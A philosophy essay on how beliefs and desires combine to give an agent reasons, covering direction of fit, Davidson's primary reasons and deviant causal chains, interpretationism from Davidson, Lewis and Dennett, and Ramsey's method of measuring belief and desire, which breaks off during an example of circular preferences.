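# How beliefs and desires must fit together to give an agent reasons, and whether machines meet the test

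## What beliefs, desires and reasons are

People usually explain what someone did by mentioning something she wanted and something she believed. A woman goes to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes the tea is there. Philosophers call this belief-desire explanation. Much work in the philosophy of action since the 1950s is about what beliefs and desires are, and how they must fit together to amount to a reason for acting. The answers also bear on which things have reasons. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, put animals, infants, computers and robots among the cases in which attributing a belief is open to dispute.

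### Belief, desire and direction of fit

"Belief" has an ordinary meaning in this literature. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, use it for the attitude of regarding something as true. Typical examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) are that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Hardly anyone is thinking about such things at a given moment, and people still believe them while asleep.

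Philosophers use "desire" more broadly than people do in ordinary talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) mentions craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches, having world conquest as a goal and having some purpose in sneaking out to the shed. Philosophers group these as "pro attitudes" and dispute whether they are one kind of mental state or several. In the broad sense that belief-desire explanation needs, a desire is any attitude that represents something as to be brought about and moves the agent towards it. It need not involve longing, so someone who drags herself to the dentist still wants to go in this sense.

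Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit, which is whether the attitude or the world has to change when the two disagree. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) shaped much of the modern discussion, illustrated this with a man who shops from a list and a detective who follows him, listing whatever is in the basket. The two lists may be identical. But if "butter" is on the list and margarine is in the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper corrects the basket, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe. A belief is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's.

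When there is no milk in the fridge, a man who believes there is some has made a mistake, but a man who wants there to be some only has an unsatisfied desire.

Saying more than this is hard. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire*, quote the usual slogan that beliefs "aim to track the world" while desires "aim to impose themselves onto the world". Beliefs and desires don't literally aim at anything, so the metaphor needs explaining, and *A State of Besire* (2021) describes two ways of trying to explain it. Michael Smith's is causal. When the man looks into the empty fridge, his belief that there is milk tends to disappear while his desire for milk tends to persist. Other philosophers appeal to standards. On one such proposal, beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires.

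Both have problems. Stubborn people keep beliefs despite what they see, and some people stop wanting a thing as soon as it is plainly out of reach. It is also odd to suppose that the world ought to contain whatever someone happens to want. Philosophers also disagree about whether a single state, called a "besire", could have both directions of fit at once. This matters to anyone who thinks that a moral conviction can move a person without a separate desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little sign of a consensus, but we can still use the modest contrast that a false belief is a mistake and an unfulfilled desire is not.

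### What a belief or desire is about

Every belief or desire has a content, which is the state of affairs that the person believes to be the case or wants to be the case. Different attitudes can have the same content. For example, one person may hope that it will snow tomorrow, another may fear that it will, and a third may believe that it will.

It can seem odd to say that a desire is for a state of affairs, because we say that Nora wants tea, and tea is a drink. Some philosophers take this phrasing literally and hold that at least some desires are simply for objects. They add that animals seem to want things without grasping any propositions about them. The reply is to ask what would satisfy Nora. She might own a cup of tea and never drink it, drink one in ten years, or drink one soon. If only the last would satisfy her, the content of her desire is that she drink some tea soon, which is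 more exact than the word "tea" conveys. The same reasoning applies to an owl that wants a vole.

A critic might answer that the boundaries of desires are not so precise, and would have a point. Nora might protest that she did not get what she wanted if the tea turned out to be stale or laced with arsenic, though she had never thought about either. Dennett suspects that language makes desires look more precise than they are. His example is a customer who asks for baked beans and hears the reply, "Yes sir. How many?" Having to say what we want pushes us to be more specific than we were.

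The notion of content is still useful, because it explains how a belief can bear on a desire. Nora wants to drink tea soon, and she believes that if she boils the kettle she can drink tea soon. Her belief bears on her desire because the same state of affairs, her drinking tea soon, is part of the content of both.

A means-end belief is a belief that doing one thing will bring about another, or help to bring it about, like Nora's belief about the kettle. Such beliefs also explain how some desires come from others. Nora wants to boil the kettle only because she wants tea, so her desire to boil it is instrumental. A desire for something at least partly for its own sake is final (many authors say "intrinsic"). The same desire can be both instrumental and final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he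 would otherwise lose sleep.

A rough way to tell what someone wants for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else is to keep asking "Why?" If someone is boiling the kettle to make tea, we can ask why they want tea. Dennett observes that the answers typically run out at survival, food, comfort, entertainment or the absence of pain. People don't expect anyone to have a further reason for wanting to be comfortable.

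But a person can want one thing because they want another, without wanting it as a means. Someone who wants to be civil may, for that reason, want not to yell at a drunk under the window. Keeping quiet is a way of being civil, not something that causes civility later. So the belief that links one desire to another is sometimes "this would be a case of that" rather than "this would lead to that".

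### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

The word "reason" can mean a consideration that favours an action or the consideration for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative (or justifying) reason for it, and it favours the tax whether or not the minister has ever thought about obesity. If she is corrupt and introduces the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that is her motivating reason, but it does not justify the tax. If an honest minister introduced the tax because it would reduce obesity, the same consideration would be both a normative and a motivating reason.

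A motivating reason can rest on a false belief. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, and nothing would even if he were right. He still acts for a reason, and anyone who knows what he believes can understand it.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing Othello's motivating reason is. Donald Davidson used the term "primary reason" for a pair of mental states, a pro attitude and a belief, and for decades most philosophers accepted that motivating reasons are mental states. That is now a minority view. Its critics argue that when Othello deliberates, he thinks about Desdemona and not about his own beliefs, so his reason is the supposed fact of her infidelity. This dispute matters less to the question of fit than one might expect. Even if the reason is the supposed fact, it can move Othello only because he believes it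 and wants something (to defend his honour, on the usual reading) to which he takes it to be relevant.

The distinction between motivation and justification matters more. Whether an agent's beliefs and desires fit together so as to give it reasons is a question about motivating reasons, so wicked or badly mistaken agents can pass the test.

### Two views of what it is to have them

According to interpretationism, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that is best made sense of by attributing them. On Dennett's account, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If a woman boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes certain phone calls, we can make sense of all these actions by attributing to her the belief that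 a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. In Davidson's version, someone trying to understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language has to work out what the speaker means, believes and wants all together.

Realism about representation holds that beliefs and desires are states inside the agent, each with its own content and causal role. Schwitzgebel rejects this view in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, but fairly summarizes its account of belief as having a representation with a suitable content that plays a suitable causal role in one's thinking. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and forgets about it. Days later, while watching a video about molluscs with his daughter, he remembers the fact and tells her. On the realist view, Kai stored something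 when he read the sentence, and the stored item helped cause his remark. Dennett compares this view to how we think about viruses. An observer can guess from the symptoms whether someone is infected, but whether the guess is right depends on what is inside the person.

### Three questions about coherence

Philosophers say that an agent's attitudes must be "coherent", and they can mean at least three different things by it.

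One question is whether a particular belief and a particular desire fit together well enough to make a reason. Beliefs alone don't lead to any particular action. A person who believes that it is going to rain will take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep the rain off and wants to stay dry. Suppose Ana wants to post a letter, believes that the bakery opens at eight, and sets off for the bakery at eight. There is nothing wrong with her desire, and her belief is true, but together they don't give her any reason to go there. Her walk makes sense if she also believes that the bakery has a postbox outside.

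A second question is whether all of an agent's attitudes fit together. Omar buys a ticket for a Friday night concert in his own city because he wants to hear the band. An hour later he books a flight for the same evening because he wants to see his sister. Each purchase makes sense given the belief and desire behind it. The problem appears only when we consider the two together, since Omar knows he can't be in both places and acting on one desire defeats the other.

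A belief can also clash with the rest of a mind. Dennett tells of a biologist who took a call from a man in a bar who wanted to settle a bet. The man asked whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett thinks we would need to hear quite a story before accepting that the man really believed rabbits are birds, because that belief conflicts so badly with everything else we assume an adult knows.

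The remaining question is whether the agent's behaviour over time serves ends that stay fixed long enough to be served. In January Clara wants to learn Spanish and pays for a course. By February she has lost interest and gives up her place, at a loss, to buy a guitar. In March she sells the guitar cheaply and signs up for Spanish again. On any given day her beliefs and desires fit together. Changing one's mind is not incoherent, and a single switch would be unremarkable, but by summer Clara has not learned Spanish, no longer has a guitar and has much less money.

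According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, philosophers of action now widely hold that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires, and Michael Bratman and others think we need intentions for long-term planning, among other things. An intention can be for the future, as when someone writing an encyclopedia entry intends to finish it by the end of the month.

These questions should be kept separate because they can have different answers. Omar passes the first and fails the second, while Clara, on any one day, passes both. If realists are right, a thing can also behave very steadily without having any reasons. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field, and in the northern hemisphere this steers them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. Their swimming serves the same end all their lives. Fred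 Dretske, a realist who thought that beliefs grow out of systems of roughly this kind, declined to credit the bacteria with beliefs because they don't learn and have only one simple indicator, where a believer has many working together. Steady behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence that a belief and a desire are producing it.

### What desires can be for

All of this concerns how attitudes fit together and leaves open what an agent can want. Perhaps it can want anything it can represent. People do seem to want some strange things, such as never to have been born, but a philosopher who ties desire closely to action may reply that this is only a wish, since nobody can do anything about it. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, contrast two dominant views of desires, as motivational states and as positive evaluations. If wanting something means seeing some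 good in it, an agent cannot want something in which it can see no good.

Another limit is how much of the world an agent's goals cover. Dennett is willing to say that a chess computer doesn't take your knight because it wants to keep its rook, but everything such a machine could be said to want is on the board. Is that a desire with an unusually small range, or does a real desire require a mind that could have wanted something else?

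These questions bear on what counts as an agent. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for reasons. A condition on having reasons is therefore more or less a condition on being an agent of that kind. If one belief only has to fit one desire, a great many things may qualify. If all the agent's beliefs and desires must fit together, or it must be able in principle to want anything it can think of, far fewer will qualify, and some people may not. However, Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that taking human intentional action as the model makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. A creature might be an agent in one of those simpler ways without having any reasons for what it does.

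## How a belief and a desire combine to make a reason

Ana, who wanted to post a letter, had a reason to walk to the bakery only if she believed there was a postbox outside. Donald Davidson's notion of a "primary reason" is the best-known account of what such a belief contributes. He introduced it in a 1963 article. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001) reprints that article alongside later ones in which he retracts some of its claims.

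A primary reason is a pair: a pro attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that a particular action is of that kind. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, uses one letter for the kind, which makes the structure easy to see. An agent does A for a reason only if, for some property F:

1. the agent has a pro attitude towards actions that are F;
2. the agent believes that doing A is F;
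3. this attitude and this belief cause the agent to do A.

In Davidson's example, a cook adds sage to a stew. She wants to do something that improves the taste of the stew, she believes that adding sage will improve it, and this desire and belief cause her to add the sage. Here F is the property of improving the taste of the stew.

Her desire is for a kind of action, and thyme, salt or another hour on the stove might have satisfied it just as well. But she does one particular thing at one particular moment, and her belief identifies that act as one of the kind she wants.

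### What the desire and the belief must share

Davidson turns the pair into a short argument. The cook need not have gone through it, but she could have done if she had been aware of her attitudes and had had the time:

- It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew.
- Adding sage will improve the taste of the stew.
- So adding sage is desirable.

The first line has to be an evaluation. "I want to improve the taste of the stew" would only report a fact about the cook, and nothing about what to do would follow from it.

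The cook's approval of improving the stew's taste extends to adding sage because both premises include the term "improving the taste of the stew". If she believed only that adding sage would use up the sage, the premises would share no term and the conclusion would not follow. She might still have a reason to add it if she wanted to clear out the cupboard, but then F would be the property of using up the sage, and the desire and the belief would again share it.

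A belief and a desire can be described with the same word and still give an agent no reason to act. In another of Davidson's examples, a man who wants to fly to London, England, boards a plane with "London" on its sign. He believes the plane is going to England, but it is going to London, Ontario. His belief is false, but it fits his desire, so he has a reason to board. If he had known that the sign meant Ontario, we could still have used the word "London" to describe both his desire and his belief, but they would have given him no reason to board.

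The belief must also be about what the agent is doing, under the description we want to explain. Davidson imagines flipping a switch to turn on the light and thereby, without knowing it, alerting a prowler. On his view this is one action with several descriptions. His desire for light and his belief about the switch explain why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler, because he didn't know that flipping it would do that. Likewise, a cook who believes that sage improves stews may add sage thinking that it is parsley. She has a general belief about sage, but she doesn't believe that she is adding any.

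A reason in this sense can be a very poor one. Davidson counts a man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint as a pro attitude, even if the man never thinks it would be worth doing, not even when he gives in. So the conclusion "adding sage is desirable" can mean only that there is something to be said for it from the cook's point of view. Davidson later gave up the idea that an agent's reasons logically entail the conclusion on which she acts, because he wanted to allow for inner conflict. If the cook also believes that sage will make a guest ill, the same form of argument would prove that adding it is both desirable and undesirable.

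### Why a fitting pair is not enough

Suppose Charles is in great pain and a man poisons him. The man wants to spare Charles pain and believes the poison will do so. He also wants Charles out of the way and believes the poison will do that too. Each pair of belief and desire gives him a reason to poison Charles. Yet he may have acted from only one pair, and Davidson points out that he could be wrong about which.

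Davidson holds that the reason someone acted on, unlike one he merely had, caused the action. When he published this view in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, which credits him with overturning that consensus. His opponents thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. For example, when a driver raises his arm as he approaches a turning, we understand what he is doing once we see that he is signalling. Davidson agrees that we do, but thinks this leaves out why the driver raised his arm. He may have known that he ought to signal but raised his arm to wave to a friend. In the case of Charles, the poisoning fits a pattern with mercy and another with self-interest, so we can't tell from the pattern which one moved him.

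The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* contrasts the many reasons we have for an action with the one we acted on. Limiting it to one is slightly too strict, since the poisoner might have acted from both motives together. But in that case both motives were causes, so Davidson's point still holds.

One objection was that beliefs and desires are states, whereas causes are events. Davidson replies that we often cite states as causes, as when a plate breaks because it had a crack, and that there is usually also a triggering event, such as a driver noticing the turning. Another objection was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people with a given desire and belief will act on them. Davidson answers that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law for predicting which blows break which windows.

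These replies show that reasons could be causes. The argument that they actually are causes is that nothing else seems to explain the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to spare Charles pain". This argument depends, as Davidson more or less admits, on the lack of a better alternative, so a plausible alternative would weaken it.

A belief and a desire that fit together may also produce no action. Someone can want something, believe that a certain act is the best way to get it, and never connect the two. Davidson compares this to failing to draw a conclusion that follows from one's beliefs, which people often do.

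### Causing "in the right way"

Davidson soon found a problem with his own condition. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief fit together, they fit what happened, and they caused it, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

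As Speaks notes, Davidson claimed only that the three conditions are necessary for acting for a reason, so the climber example does not refute him. But it shows that they are not sufficient. We have to add that the belief and the desire cause the action "in the right way", and then explain what the right way is.

The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that events must follow, at least roughly, the course that the agent had in mind. This deals with a case of Daniel Bennett's in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman's plan involved a bullet and no pigs. It does not help with the climber, because there the trouble comes before anything has happened outside him. Davidson considers adding that the belief and desire must first make the climber want to loosen his hold. But nerves might intervene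 there too, either in producing the new want or between the want and his fingers. (Davidson later came to treat intending as a further state in its own right.)

Speaks sketches a two-part answer. We do some things by doing something else, as when the gunman tries to kill by pulling a trigger. The result of such an action must come about according to the agent's plan. Other actions, such as opening one's hand, are basic, meaning we don't do them by doing anything else. The agent's attitudes must keep guiding a basic action until it ends. This seems to give the right result for the climber. Someone who opens his hand on purpose can stop halfway if he changes his mind, whereas the climber's desire set off a spasm but did not guide it after that.

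However, "guiding" is very close to what we were trying to explain. A desire might sustain a tremor for as long as the desire lasted, and we would not call that guidance. Butterfill argues in *Two kinds of purposive action* that the problem is built into the phrase "in the right way". Intuitively, a belief causes an action in the right way when the action is a rational consequence of the belief. But that is just what we mean by saying that the agent acted for that reason, so the phrase only names what needs explaining.

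Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a belief and a desire to cause an action. He still thought that reasons are causes, since we can know that one thing caused another without being able to state the exact conditions under which it does. That seems a fair defence, but he had complained that his opponents could not explain the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to", and Speaks asks whether Davidson's own "because" is any better explained.

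### Strength and probability

So far, the cook's desire for a better stew and belief that sage will help have been all or nothing. Real choices usually involve several desires of different strengths, and beliefs held with more or less confidence. Davidson accepted that a single belief and desire cannot represent this, and that any serious theory for predicting people's actions from their reasons would have to weigh those reasons against each other.

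The simplest way to extend the schema is to multiply the strength of the agent's desire for F by the probability she assigns to doing A being F. The product is the weight of her reason to do A.

Suppose Lena has one free evening. She would love to see a sold-out opera and could queue for returned tickets. She would also quite like to see a film. Her desire to see the opera has a strength of 10, and her desire to see the film has a strength of 4. She thinks she has a 30% chance of getting an opera ticket and a 90% chance of getting into the cinema.

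- Queue for the opera: 10 × 0.3 = 3.0
- Go to the cinema: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6

The cinema scores higher, although she wants the opera more than twice as much. If a friend tells her that people return tickets all the time, and she raises her estimate of getting one to 50%, the opera scores 5.0 and she should queue, even though her desires haven't changed. The opera scores higher once she puts the chance of a ticket above 36%, because 10 × 0.36 = 3.6, the cinema's score.

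Only the ratio between the strengths matters here, so 20 and 8 would have given the same choice. The sums also leave out any harm from a failed attempt. If Lena hates standing in the rain, we have to include that separately as a negative value. When an option is relevant to several desires, we add up the products, and decision theorists call the total an expected utility. The contents of the belief and the desire still have to match. Lena may be 99% sure that the cinema has red seats, but this adds nothing to the total unless she cares about the colour of the seats.

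The "strength" of a desire, though, can mean either how much it moves someone or how good a reason she judges it to be. Davidson thinks that the two can differ, and that this is how people can act against their own better judgement. If Lena's numbers record her judgement, she may work out that she should go to the cinema and still join the queue instead.

### The objection that reasons are facts

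Jonathan Dancy holds that reasons are facts rather than mental states, much like the critics who say that Othello's reason is the supposed infidelity and not his belief in it. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, agrees that what justifies going to a shop for milk is the fact that it has milk.

Sometimes a person's own belief is the reason. Dancy describes a man who believes that a cliff is crumbling and avoids it because he knows that anyone with that belief will be nervous and more likely to fall. He would have this reason even if the cliff were sound. The oddity of this case makes it clear that ordinary climbers stay away because of the cliff, not because of their beliefs. Stout makes a similar point about football. Leaving injury time aside, the rule is that the referee should blow the final whistle when 90 minutes have been played. If the rule were to blow it when he *believes*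 that 90 minutes have been played, a referee who blew it after 85 minutes, sincerely believing that 90 had passed, would have made no mistake.

The obvious difficulty is false belief. Hooker (2013), in *Introduction*, describes Jill, who hits Jack in the face because she believes it will make him hideous. In fact, his injuries make him better looking. Since it isn't a fact that hitting him would make him hideous, no such fact can explain why she hit him.

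Dancy answers that an explanation of action need not cite a truth. We can say that the referee blew the whistle because, as he believed, 90 minutes had been played, even if they had not. Stout finds this extraordinary, since a true explanation ought to cite truths. Constantine Sandis, whose reply Hooker summarizes, suggests that Jill's reason does not itself explain anything. The explanation of the blow is the whole statement that her reason for hitting Jack was that it would make him hideous, and this statement is true. Sandis's version seems better to me than Dancy's in only one respect that matters here, which is that it keeps the false belief without using a falsehood to explain anything.

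A defender of Davidson can concede much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the causal theory is compatible with the view that reasons are what our attitudes represent. The cook's reason would then be that sage improves the taste, and her believing it would be part of what causes her to act. In *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, Darwall (2003) thinks the dispute is partly verbal, because some philosophers use "motivating reason" for the state that moves the agent and Dancy uses it for the consideration the agent has in view. Either way, the cook's belief must still connect with something she wants, so the contents of the belief and the desire must still match. Davidson would mainly have to stop calling the pair of states the reason.

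### Pursuing a purpose and acting for a reason

Darwall thinks one part of Dancy's criticism is not merely verbal, namely that having a goal differs from taking something to be a reason. Butterfill argues that there are two kinds of purposive action along these lines. Someone who sees that the last bus is about to leave may break into a run without thinking of reaching the door in time or hoping that the driver will see them and wait. They may feel only dismay. Butterfill calls an action like this "information-based but unreflective". When someone acts for a reason, by contrast, they are aware of something as favouring the action and act partly because of that awareness.

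Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She might adore lilies, or she might dislike them but enjoy being given flowers. Those whom Butterfill calls Mentalists, including Davidson, say that what is in Ashwin's mind determines which of these is his reason. Those whom he calls Teleologists say that it depends on what the action needs in order to succeed in its normal way. On Ruth Millikan's version, that means whatever explains why such actions succeeded in the past. Butterfill proposes that Teleologists are right about unreflective actions and Mentalists are right about actions done for reasons.

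Butterfill's evidence for the unreflective kind is an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then make it ill, which gives it an aversion to the solution, but keep it away from the solution until it has recovered. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes sugar. When the solution arrives, the rat avoids it and then stops pressing. Butterfill takes this to show that the rat was pursuing sugar and had not yet discovered that it no longer liked it. Because he doubts that rats think about reasons, he counts this as acting with a purpose but without awareness of a reason.

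The early pressing is weaker evidence than Butterfill suggests, because a habit formed before the illness would also have survived it. The prompt stop is harder to explain as habit. Butterfill admits that his description leaves out the controls, and that learned associations might yet explain the behaviour.

Butterfill's contrasting example is Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger while knowing that bad driving won't impress her. Butterfill says that Tom's action is purposive but irrational from Tom's own point of view, and that Teleologists can't account for this because nothing about the situation would make such an action normally succeed. But if Tom knows that overtaking won't impress her, it is unclear in what sense he does it to impress her. He may half believe that it will work, or he may enjoy feeling daring. In either case, an ordinary belief-desire pair would explain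 what he did.

Davidson can also reply that he never required people to reflect. On his view, someone who runs for a bus need only have attitudes from which she *could* have reasoned that running was desirable. Most of what people do without thinking meets this condition, but it is less clear that the rat's behavior does, since the rat may be unable to reason to any such conclusion however much time it has. Susan Hurley, however, holds that animals can have reasons of their own without reflecting on them.

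## Coherence as a condition for having beliefs and desires

Ana's walk to the bakery makes sense if she wants to post a letter and believes there is a postbox outside. It also makes sense if she wants bread and believes the bakery sells it, or if she wants to avoid her brother and believes he never goes there. Someone who sees only the walk can't tell which of these explains it. For almost any belief we give Ana, we can find a desire that would make her walk reasonable.

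Assigning numbers to beliefs and desires does not settle which ones led to a choice. Lena wanted to see the opera more than the film, but chose the cinema because she thought she was much more likely to get in. She would have made the same choice if she had wanted the film more, by 10 to 4, and had put her chances of getting in at 40% for the cinema and 90% for the opera. Multiplying the strength of each desire by the chance of getting in gives 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 for the cinema and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 for the opera.

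Yet we do find out what people believe and want, and Davidson, Dennett and the philosopher David Lewis give broadly the same account of how. We assume that the person is largely rational, meaning that her beliefs mostly agree with each other and with what she can see, and that she mostly does what would get her what she wants if those beliefs were true. Then we look for the beliefs and desires that best fit this assumption across everything she does. If Ana leaves home with an envelope and comes back with neither envelope nor bread, a desire to post a letter explains her trip better than a desire to buy bread.

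They also claim that if the assumption were not even roughly true of something, that thing would have no beliefs or desires.

### Davidson's argument from content

Davidson used the term "radical interpretation" for an interpreter's task of making sense of a speaker whose language is wholly unknown to him. Suppose the speaker calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson thought the interpreter could choose either reading as long as he kept to it. But he can't begin unless he assumes that most of what she believes is true and consistent by his own standards.

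This assumption is called the principle of charity. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas note in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson later divided it into principles of correspondence and coherence. Roughly, correspondence is about whether the speaker's beliefs fit the world, and coherence is about whether they fit each other.

Davidson (2004) argues in *Problems of Rationality* that charity is more than advice to interpreters, because a belief's connections with other attitudes are part of what makes it the belief it is. If a man doesn't think that ice is cold, or solid, or has anything to do with water, it is hard to see how he could believe that a piece of ice is melting. Similarly, a belief that it is about to rain should tend to make a person who wants to stay dry pick up an umbrella. Someone who lacks one of these connections is an odd believer, but if all of them are missing,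 we have no reason to call the state a belief about rain.

This is a good argument that no one can have just one belief, but a weaker argument that a whole mind must be coherent. The man's belief about ice needs other beliefs about cold and water, but it does not obviously need to agree with his beliefs about his marriage. A mind might consist of several parts, each coherent internally but in conflict with the others. Davidson later accepted something close to this. He also admits that there is no definite list of principles a thinker must follow, and that the background of rationality can differ from person to person.

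### Lewis and the facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), in an article also called "Radical Interpretation", gives the interpreter far more information. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his whole physical history and what he would have done if things had been different. From these facts she has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

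Lewis proposes six constraints on the interpreter's answer, two of which are about rationality. Under his version of charity, she should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has had. Under the rationalization principle, these beliefs and desires should give Karl good reasons for what he does. The other constraints are largely about language, for example that Karl usually asserts only what he thinks very probably true. Lewis thought that Davidson had relied too much on language, and that the interpreter should settle Karl's beliefs and desires first and his meanings afterwards.

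Lewis doubted that two very different accounts of Karl could both satisfy all six constraints perfectly. If they did, he said, we should conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. This makes his view hard to refute, which is partly a weakness.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises a related objection. If the interpreter can always adjust Karl's beliefs and desires to suit his movements, then whatever he does confirms the two principles, and we learn nothing about him from them. For example, if Karl walks into a wall, she can say that he wanted to hit it. Lewis can reply that charity rules this out, since nothing in Karl's life has given him cause to want to hit a wall. That seems right, but then the assumption of rationality has content only if something stops the interpreter from inventing a new desire whenever she needs one.

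Lewis (1983) later says, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl is one of many members of his kind. This naturally suggests that a state in Karl could count as a belief because of what such states usually do in people, even if it does something strange in him. Coherence would then be a condition on Karl's kind, and Karl himself might fall well short of it.

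### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can take the physical stance and use the laws of nature, as we do with a pot on a burner. We can take the design stance and assume the thing will do what its makers built it to do, as we do with an alarm clock. Or we can take the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent.

For Dennett, being a believer consists in being reliably predictable by this last method, so belief depends directly on coherence. The method begins by assuming rationality, so it can't predict a thing whose behaviour bears no relation to any sensible set of beliefs and desires. Such a thing therefore has no beliefs.

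Dennett thinks that claims about what someone believes can be objectively true. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, and says that they would be missing a pattern that is really there. But he accepts that two interpretations may predict someone's behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

Dennett also allows the pattern to be very simple, and would give an ordinary thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recounts his point that if the same device were connected to a water tank, its "belief" that the room is too cold would become a belief about the water level. We cannot so easily change what a system's beliefs are about when it has many senses and many ways of responding. Dennett thus agrees with Davidson that a state's connections settle what it is about, but he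 sees no sharp line between the thermostat and us.

A realist about representation can accept most of this as a description of how we find out what people think. But for a realist, Ana's orderly behaviour is only evidence of her inner states, which could remain even if her behaviour became disorderly. Davidson's argument from content is the more serious challenge, because the realist has to explain what makes an inner state a belief about ice if not its connections with other beliefs.

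### Ramsey's method

In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to make the assumption that a person is rational precise. If her choices are coherent enough, we can work out from those choices alone both how strongly she believes things and how much she wants things.

Suppose Priya might win one of three prizes. She likes a week in Lisbon best, then a weekend in the mountains, then a book token. Someone is about to toss a coin, and she doesn't care how it lands except for what she might win. (Ramsey called a proposition "ethically neutral" if the agent doesn't care in itself whether it is true.) We offer her two gambles:

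- Lisbon if the coin lands heads, the token if it lands tails
- the token if the coin lands heads, Lisbon if it lands tails

Priya is indifferent between the two gambles. If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the gamble that pays Lisbon on heads. So she must believe to degree one half that the coin will land heads.

Let *h* be her degree of belief in heads, and let *L* and *T* be the utilities of Lisbon and the token, that is, how much she wants each. Her indifference means that *hL* + (1 − *h*)*T* = *hT* + (1 − *h*)*L*, which simplifies to (2*h* − 1)(*L* − *T*) = 0. She prefers Lisbon to the token, so *L* − *T* is not zero, and *h* must be 0.5.

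We can now use the coin to measure Priya's desires. Let Lisbon have a utility of 10 and the token a utility of 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water. If Priya finds a prize exactly as good as a coin toss between Lisbon and the token, that prize has a utility of 5. A prize as good as a toss between Lisbon and the prize at 5 has a utility of 7.5, and one as good as a toss between the prizes at 7.5 and 5 has a utility of 6.25. By continuing to halve the gaps, we can place any prize as precisely as we like. Suppose the weekend in the mountains has a utility of 7.

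The last step is to measure a belief. Priya doesn't know whether it rained in Oslo yesterday, and doesn't care. We offer her a choice between the mountains for certain and a gamble that pays Lisbon if it rained in Oslo and the token if it did not. She is indifferent. If *p* is her degree of belief that it rained, then:

7 = 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.7

Before we had measured her desires, we could have learned very little from this last indifference, because a belief of 0.5 and a utility of 5 for the mountains would have fitted it just as well. Lena's choice was uninformative because different combinations of belief and desire could explain it. The coin solves this problem by letting us measure her desires first.

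But the method works only if Priya is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that Ramsey's definition assumes that a person's degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1. So if Priya is 70% sure that it rained in Oslo, she should be indifferent between a prize with a utility of 3 and a gamble that pays Lisbon only if it did *not* rain. If she finds the gamble as good as a prize with a utility of 6, we have measured her belief that it rained as both 0.7 and 0.4, and have no reason to prefer either number.

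Ramsey became more cautious about what he had measured. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he stopped treating such probabilities as psychological quantities and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility. This suits an interpretationist, who can say that Priya's belief of 0.7 simply is the number we need to make sense of her choices, but a realist will want to know what in Priya makes her choose as if she had that number.

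### Preferences that go in a circle

Davidson describes someone who wants to rent one of three houses. The large house costs $1,000 a month, the medium one $800 and the small one $600. She prefers the large house to the medium one because the difference in rent is slight for the extra space. She prefers the medium house to the small one for the same reason. But she prefers the small house to the large one because the difference in rent between those two is big enough to matter.

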